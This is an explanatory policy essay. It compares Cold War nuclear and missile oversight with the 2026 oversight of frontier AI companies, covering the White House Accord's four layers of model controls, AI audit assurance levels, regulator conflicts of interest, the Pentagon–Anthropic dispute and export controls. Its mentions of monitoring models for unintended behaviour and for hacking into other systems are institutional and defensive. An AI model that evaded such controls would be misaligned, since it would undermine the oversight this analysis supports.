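Safety objections could succeed much faster with a senior official's support. Reviewers of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could fire it by tampering with the launch circuits. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the Navy's proposed remedy was inadequate, and Walske supported him. The Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and Shay received a pay rise.

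### Four questions for an inspector

Inspectors' expertise is useful only if the rest of the oversight arrangement lets them apply it. Four questions help show whether it does.

| Question | Naval Reactors | Sandia's safety engineers |
|---|---|---|
| What may it see? | Designs, shipyards, crews and used reactor cores | Weapon designs and tests, but less of what happened in the field |
| Whom does it tell? | A director who can act | Often the officials whose decisions it was criticising |
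| Who pays it? | The government, through the Energy and Navy budgets | The government, mainly through the civilian weapons budget |
| What can it stop? | The building or operation of a reactor | Nothing, unless a more senior official agreed |

Sandia's government funding was fairly steady and did not come from the Air Force, but that did not make Sandia effective. An inspector can also depend on people's goodwill. In 1989 Sandia's president wanted to stay on good terms with the people he dealt with most, so he softened the letter about the W69 and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had proposed.

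Sandia's experience also suggests that an inspector who cannot stop the work needs direct access to someone who can. For years, Sandia's warnings went to officials who had reasons to ignore them. Cheney took the missiles off alert after the warnings had reached him, Congress and the public.

### The White House Accord

Outside inspection of AI companies is now about to become more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the government now lists under SpaceX. The accord is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

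1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

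Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies have no legal duty to follow it (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

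The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the government's Super Intelligence Force. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
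| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would check. The accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards.

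#### What the auditors may see and do

The quoted text does not specify which records, models or staff a company must make available. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a filter to block questions about biological weapons only in English. If the filter works in English, it could pass the audit even if anyone could get answers to the same questions in French.

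The auditor reports to the board committee, which is better than reporting to the managers who run the models, since those managers might want to hide a problem. But directors also have to consider the company's profits, and the accord does not require them or the auditor to tell the government or the public about a serious finding.

The company hires the auditor, who can't delay a release or shut down a model and has to persuade the committee to do so. This makes the auditor's position closer to Sandia's than to Rickover's, with the added difficulty that the company can choose not to rehire the auditor.

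The accord could still do some good. An outsider checking whether safeguards were running might have found the platforms where Anthropic's biological weapons filters were switched off for almost a year. A company that has announced an audit may also find it embarrassing to ignore the results.

### How much an audit can establish

An auditor learns much less from reading a company's description of its filters than from examining the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences clear to people who rely on an audit.

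| Level | What the audit involves | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides | Now; it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | Uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
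| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They might need to see a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company used its computers, and minutes of meetings where it made safety decisions. They could also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

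Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's, which would address the problem in the English-language filter example. They also want each finding to expire automatically when the conditions behind it change, for instance when a company connects a model to the internet.

Even the second level would leave a company some room to deceive its auditors. Naval Reactors is harder to deceive because it trains the operators, sees the designs and can examine the used cores. An AI auditor depends on the company to say which models exist and where they are running. The proposal therefore calls for governments, charities and AI companies to fund research on the higher levels.

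### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors would save governments from having to supply all the expertise themselves, which matters because government AI institutes struggle to match laboratories' salaries. Private auditors can also change their methods faster than a government can change its rules. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, so they know how to do so safely.

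Private auditors are also more politically independent, since a White House that dislikes a finding can pressure its own testers more easily than a private firm. Several competing auditors would together be less likely than a single public body to miss a problem, at least if they used different methods.

The main argument against private auditors is that they may want to please the companies that pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI company could similarly look for an auditor who asks few questions. A lenient audit might be worse than none if customers and officials relied on it.

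To reduce this danger, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, all the companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor and pay it from that fund.

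Someone also has to inspect the auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors after Enron and other scandals, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from it, but this body would subject their own work to stricter checks.

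So private auditing would work best with some government authority behind it. The accord provides none, although according to its text it may make sense to turn its measures into law later. The June 2026 executive order on early access to models provided none either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* quotes both men.

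Aguirre is right that someone outside the company needs the power to stop a release, but it does not have to be the auditor. An auditor who could do so alone would need the legal protections and public accountability of a government official. It would be simpler to require auditors to report any serious danger simultaneously to the board and to an official who can order a temporary suspension. Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the laboratories could get such warnings out sooner, much as Rickover's representatives did at the shipyards.

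## Separating the regulator from the promoter

An inspector who can stop dangerous work may be reluctant to do so if their agency is also responsible for making the technology succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted nuclear power from 1954 until Congress split it up in 1974. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have pushed its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to make things easier for the nuclear industry again.

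### Three laws

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five commissioners in charge of an almost complete government monopoly. Private companies could not use nuclear energy commercially, so there was no industry to regulate.

Congress changed this in 1954, mostly for reasons of foreign policy. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, according to the NRC's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). In 1953, Commissioner Thomas Murray described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it won.

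The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. In January 1955 it offered to do research for companies at its own laboratories, give them money for their own research and let them use government fuel free for seven years. It could therefore subsidise a reactor and then judge whether the same reactor was safe enough to license.

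The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 ended this arrangement. The NRC took over licensing and safety, while a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the development of nuclear power. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

### How a company got a licence

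Under the 1954 law, a company that wanted to run a reactor went through these steps:

1. It submitted a safety analysis covering the site, the design and the planned operation.
2. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the analysis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed it separately.
3. The commissioners considered both sets of advice and decided whether to grant a construction permit.
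4. Once the company had built the plant, it needed an operating licence before it could load fuel.

The company could get the construction permit without a final design, as long as it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk. The AEC could investigate the remaining questions during construction, which made sense when nobody had much experience with large reactors. But by the time the AEC decided on the operating licence, the company would have spent a lot of money on a plant that was worthless without one.

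### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes new fuel as it runs, and engineers knew much less about it than about water-cooled reactors. The application was the first under the AEC's subsidy programme.

The advisory committee told the commissioners there was "insufficient information" to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted the company could answer the open questions on its planned schedule, and it wanted the AEC to do more experiments.

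That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending a budget request when a congressman suggested that the company never meant to build the reactor. Strauss answered that it would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who was also arguing for research money, revealed the advisory committee's doubts. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the committee's report. It offered one to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, only if the members kept the report confidential.

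The AEC's own staff were more optimistic because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

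Vance's remark is good evidence that the AEC's wish to promote nuclear power affected its decision. It does not show that the commissioners were indifferent to safety, since they expected to settle the open questions before the reactor ran and could still refuse the operating licence. After several years of low-power tests, a problem with the sodium coolant melted 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*).

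The dispute led Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, to have his staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Anderson instead proposed to establish the advisory committee permanently in law, make its reports on licence applications public, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures.

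### Price-Anderson

The AEC did not fight very hard, because Anderson had attached his measures to a bill it badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost more than that. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided additional insurance.

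The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided another $500 million and limited the owner's liability to the combined $560 million. If an accident had caused $2 billion of damage, the victims could have claimed only $560 million unless Congress voted for more. Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

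The act ensured that some money would be available to potential victims, but its main purpose was to get companies to build reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar bargain for AI. A federal body would certify developers that manage and document their risks well, and a cap on liability would give developers a reason to seek certification.

Offering laboratories a cap on liability in exchange for certification might persuade them to accept scrutiny that Congress is unwilling to impose. But a cap leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents, and it weakens the laboratories' incentive to prevent them. The bargain is worthwhile only if certification is demanding, and a certifier that also wants the industry to grow would be tempted to make it easy.

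### Why Congress split the AEC

In the late 1960s companies began ordering much larger reactors. Experts realised that a molten core from a reactor this size might break through the containment building, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this kind of system on a small model. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had let the ordinary coolant escape.

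The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC could have explained this and taken time to investigate. Instead it tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it hurried to write temporary rules. It was under pressure to license plants faster. It was also seeking the president's support for breeder reactors, and had already diverted money to them from safety research on ordinary reactors.

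The news came out anyway, and some critics demanded that the AEC shut down all operating plants. Public hearings on the rules took 135 days and revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The final rules differed from the temporary ones in a few small but important ways, so the episode damaged the AEC's reputation more than it discredited its engineering.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". This was a real change of policy, but many people still did not trust one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Some supporters of nuclear power also wanted to split the two jobs. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster.

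The split gave the final say on safety to NRC commissioners who had no reactor programme of their own to protect. Most of the licensing and rule-making work continued as before. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission complained that the NRC still had "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

The NRC then became much stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. The accident seems to have changed the regulator's behaviour more than the split did, although the AEC might have found it harder to respond so firmly.

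### The case for a regulator that also promotes

The public blames a nuclear regulator for an accident but rarely for a power plant that was never built. If the regulator delays a reactor by five years, the local utility may burn coal in the meantime. Air pollution from coal kills people, but nobody counts those deaths as a failure of nuclear regulation. Longstreth and colleagues point out that nuclear power has been far safer than coal, so an overcautious nuclear regulator could leave the public less safe overall.

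President Trump made this argument in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He noted that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He also objected that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, which gives the agency a reason to take longer.

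Plants took longer to complete. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second took thirteen years, from 1974 to 1987. In a 1981 survey, plant operators said the NRC's constant new orders and reporting requirements distracted them from running their plants safely.

In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that NRC inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41 per cent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Utilities paid for the study, but the NRC's own inspector general reported the next year that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

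Even so, the lack of a duty to promote cannot explain all of the delay, because licensing had already slowed under the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Walker and Wellock give a smaller increase, from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970. Between 1965 and 1970, the licensing and inspection workload grew about sixfold, while the regulatory staff grew by only half. In 1971, a court also ordered the AEC to examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly, which added about two years to pending decisions.

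The market also mattered, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and financing became difficult. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Trump's figure of two also excludes more than 40 reactors that the NRC allowed to start running at full power in the 1980s, because most of them had received their construction permits earlier. In 1990, Congress required the NRC to recover at least 90 per cent of its budget through fees from the companies it serves.

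The NRC also corrected some of its excesses without having a duty to promote nuclear power. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it concentrated on serious risks. Two years later the NRC introduced a system that grades problems at a plant by their importance to safety. The industry praised it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry.

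### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Congress was about to "erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight". This seems exaggerated, because the act kept the NRC an independent body with five commissioners, as the Harvard Law Review noted. A regulator can also make decisions on time and consider the effects of delay without being responsible for the industry's growth.

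Trump's order went further, criticising the NRC for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy and setting a national goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, four times the 2024 level. The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required the new rules to limit decisions on new reactors to 18 months as well. A regulator that works towards a target for the industry's size is in much the same position as the AEC after 1954.

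The NRC had made several major changes by early December 2026:

- In March it finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for many kinds of reactor. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that these rules rely much more on probabilistic risk assessment, and that they leave out a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable".
- In October it allowed companies to reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had tested, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.
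- In early November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- On 17 November it published a rule that limits the advisory committee to the reviews the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

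The NRC now completes reviews faster. It finished its technical review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 per cent under budget. Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews miss hazards, because building a reactor and gaining experience with it takes years. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving the NRC were its "very senior, most experienced folks".

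Limiting the advisory committee to new or notable questions would save time, and the committee's chairman supports the change. But the committee could then miss an unexpected problem with a familiar design. In 1966 it was the first to warn that molten fuel could break through containment, and that warning concerned ordinary water-cooled reactors.

#### How independent is the NRC now?

The administration fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson and placed staff from its Department of Government Efficiency at the agency. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before the agency proposes them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering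 the NRC. Under that reading, the president could remove a commissioner who refuses to send a rule to the White House.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) also quotes scholars who disagree about how far the ruling reaches. One of them, Ari Peskoe of Harvard, noted that it did not explicitly end protections for members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But a commissioner who wants to refuse a licence the president favours must now consider the risk of dismissal.

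The October rule on test data creates a different problem. The Department of Energy promotes new reactors, and in his order Trump told the NRC not to reconsider risks that the department had already dealt with. If the NRC followed that instruction literally, the promoter would again decide part of whether a reactor is safe. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, and it added a passage to the final rule confirming that its safety standards have not changed.

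### AI bodies with two jobs

Several of the public bodies that oversee AI also belong to, or work for, organisations that want the industry to grow.

| Body | Its part in safety | Its interest in the industry's success |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests frontier models | Belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates the federal response to AI risks | Its chair, Jay Clayton, puts staying ahead of China first |
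| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models | Supports the development and use of AI in Europe |

CAISI cannot license models, so it cannot repeat the AEC's mistake of approving a doubtful design. Its conflict of interest is more likely to affect which models it tests, what it publishes and how bluntly it warns officials. Outsiders can hardly check for this while its assessments are unpublished.

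Clayton's priority resembles Murray's in 1953, when fear of losing a race to the Soviet Union helped persuade Congress to give the AEC its duty to promote. The fear may be justified in both cases, but it still gives officials a reason to postpone safety questions, as the commissioners did with the Fermi reactor.

The European office's conflict is a little different because most of the leading models it regulates come from American companies. It may be stricter with those companies than with the European developers it is trying to help, or the American companies may at least accuse it of this.

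Some writers see an advantage in combining promotion and regulation. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) praises the 1954 law for encouraging commercial development under one federal regulator and recommends similarly clear, central rules for AI. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies, but it does not require the regulator to promote the industry as well. The nuclear industry kept a single federal safety regulator after 1974.

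In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would promote AI research and share its benefits as well as monitor safety. Combining these jobs is easier to justify in an international agency than in a national one. Governments can choose not to join an international agency, and the offer of benefits may persuade them to accept inspections. A national regulator doesn't need to offer benefits because its government can require inspections by law.

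### What separation costs

In the 1950s, Anderson's staff worried that an agency that only regulated would not attract good engineers. The worry was reasonable when the AEC's laboratories employed many of the country's reactor experts. When Congress later split the AEC, the laboratories went to the agency that promoted nuclear power.

Separating the two roles would lose less expertise in AI, because companies employ most of the experts and the government has few to divide. CAISI's testers could do much the same work outside the Commerce Department if they kept their access to classified information and large computers, but moving a small staff could disrupt its work for a year or more.

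The loss of political support is a bigger risk. An agency that helps an industry has supporters who will defend its budget, while one that only imposes costs may have none. Wellock and Boyle describe how the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and Domenici's threat came less than twenty years later. CAISI is much smaller than the NRC, and some of its current supporters in Congress value it partly because it helps American companies.

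Naval Reactors also shows that one office can both build a technology and keep it safe. But the Navy has its own reason to prevent accidents, because its crews live beside the reactors and it could lose a ship. The AEC promoted plants owned by private companies, and the people living near them bore much of the risk. Frontier AI is closer to the AEC's situation, which favours separating promotion from regulation once an AI body can license or block a model.

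Until then, Anderson's reforms of 1957 offer a simpler option. Congress could give CAISI a permanent committee of outside experts and require CAISI to publish the committee's advice on each major model, removing only dangerous details and trade secrets. Officials could still overrule the committee to help the industry, but they would have to do so publicly.

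## Replacing the buyer's power when private laboratories own the technology

An AI agency with no duty to promote the industry would still need a way to make companies do what it asks. The Air Force had power over the missile builders because it paid them. Frontier laboratories get most of their money from investors and customers outside government, so a government that wants similar power needs another source of it.

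### What a missile contract let the Air Force do

The Air Force's control over a contractor had several parts:

1. It wrote the specification, so the company worked towards the government's goal.
2. It paid the company's costs, plus a fee.
3. It could audit the books and ask for drawings and test results.
4. It approved design changes, and under configuration control it could refuse to pay for a change it had not approved.
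5. It controlled security clearances, which engineers needed for classified work.
6. It could hire a rival, as it did when it had Martin develop Titan as a backup to Convair's Atlas.

Most of the government's other powers as a buyer depended on its paying the contractor's costs. Under a fixed-price contract, a company delivers a product for an agreed sum and keeps whatever it does not spend. That works only if both sides can estimate the cost, which nobody could do for a new kind of missile. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the company's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. If the two sides expect a guidance system to cost $100 million and agree on a $7 million fee, but it ends up costing $130 million, the government pays $137 million.

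The armed services had relied on cost-plus contracts during the Second World War, and the Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947 made them a permanent option in peacetime. The act banned fees that rose with the actual cost and gave the services the right to inspect the plants and audit the books of companies with these contracts.

A company that knows the government will cover its costs has little reason to save money, so the government had to watch the spending closely. Those checks also gave officials a detailed view of the work. A laboratory that spends its investors' money has no such reason to show the government its books.

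The companies also needed the military as a customer. Johnson writes that aircraft and space firms had to innovate rapidly or go out of business, because the military demanded state-of-the-art performance. Even so, Convair withheld documents and misled Air Force officers in 1955. The Air Force had a contractual right to information, but it still needed people at the plant who could tell when something was missing.

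### How a frontier laboratory differs

Anthropic's filings before it sold shares to the public in November 2026 show how little it depends on any one customer. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the company had also held a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole sum in those nine months, it would have been about 0.6 per cent of the revenue, or just over a day's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

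| | Air Force missiles in the 1950s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Air Force | Customers and investors |
| Who sets the goal | The Air Force, in its specification | The company |
| Who owns the design | The Air Force paid for it and could have it changed | The company |
| Who employs the experts | The contractors, with a separate firm checking them for the Air Force | Mostly the companies |
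| How many customers there are | One | More than 11,900 at Anthropic that spend at least $100,000 a year |
| How fast the product changes | New versions take years | New versions take months |
| Who bears the harm | Launch crews, people living near the bases, and the Air Force itself | Users and people who never dealt with the company |

The last difference affects what a buyer will insist on. When an Atlas exploded, the Air Force lost a missile it had paid for, and sometimes a launch site. A business that buys an AI model may lose nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers, so it has less reason to demand protection against such misuse.

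Anthropic's owners face some unusual limits. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its directors. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The law also requires the company to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements may restrain the company, but none of them makes it accountable to the government.

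### Purchase conditions

A government can refuse to buy a model unless the seller accepts its conditions. This requires no new law, and private customers may copy the conditions a large agency has worked out. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to use its position as a buyer to get restrictions removed from a model.

Anthropic had supplied the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that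 Friday to agree, TechRadar reported.

Each side had a reasonable argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out the department's view that the government, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's directors. Anthropic replied that its model, Claude, was not ready for these uses. Amodei said he had offered to help make the technology more reliable and that the department had not accepted.

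On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for it. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the ban covered only their direct work on the department's contracts.

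#### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". A federal judge in California suspended that designation in March and set it aside in August, finding that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit the definition.

The other law, from 2018, also covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they thought its motives irrelevant.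 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the full court to reconsider. They feared that companies would hesitate to build safeguards if the department could ban them for doing so. They also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before completing the formal determination. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings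 three times since 2018.

#### What the Pentagon could force

The Pentagon could stop using Claude and make its contractors stop using it for Pentagon work, but it could not make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic depended far less on military orders than Convair had. The appeals court noted that the company's reported value had passed $900 billion since the ban. When the court refused to suspend the ban earlier in the year, it called Anthropic's possible loss "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

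The ban also cost the buyer something. The former officials pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

Unless Congress writes purchase conditions into law, they may weaken safeguards as easily as they strengthen them, because the buyer sets them to get what it wants. The Air Force wanted missiles that did not blow up on the launch pad, so its interests overlapped with safety. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and the other laboratories could see what had happened to a company that refused.

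### Export controls

While the courts considered the ban, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

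Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that the company said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. The department later let a few trusted partners use the models. It withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

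Anthropic brought Fable back with additional cybersecurity safeguards after what it called productive talks with the government, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The safeguards may have been the company's own idea, but it had a strong reason to offer something because the Commerce Department had stopped all sales of two major products, whereas the Pentagon had threatened one contract. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

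Export controls therefore let officials act quickly, without a contract or a new law. But they govern foreigners' access, not safety. A company that learned to verify citizenship could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans, and its American employees could still use the model internally. The controls also cannot recall an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded.

The secrecy made the order less useful as oversight because other laboratories could not learn from it what they needed to fix. The Air Force had at least given its contractors a specification of what a missile had to do to be accepted.

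### Compulsory production

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. The threat was hard to reconcile with the ban, since the government would be treating the same product as both essential to the military and dangerous.

The act would work best if the government wanted a product that a laboratory already sold but other customers were ahead in the queue. It is much less clear that officials could use it to make a laboratory retrain a model to do things the model now refuses to do. It also offers little help to an official who wants to hold a model back, because its main purpose is to get products to the government sooner.

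Its powers to collect information are more useful for oversight. In October 2023 President Biden used them to make developers of very large models report on training and safety test results. But a reporting duty that rests only on a presidential order can end as soon as the president changes, as this one did when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Disclosure laws

California and New York have put such duties into state law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models used internally, and may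 not punish employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws give officials some of the information that a buyer could get through a contract, and each state can sue a company that breaks the rules.

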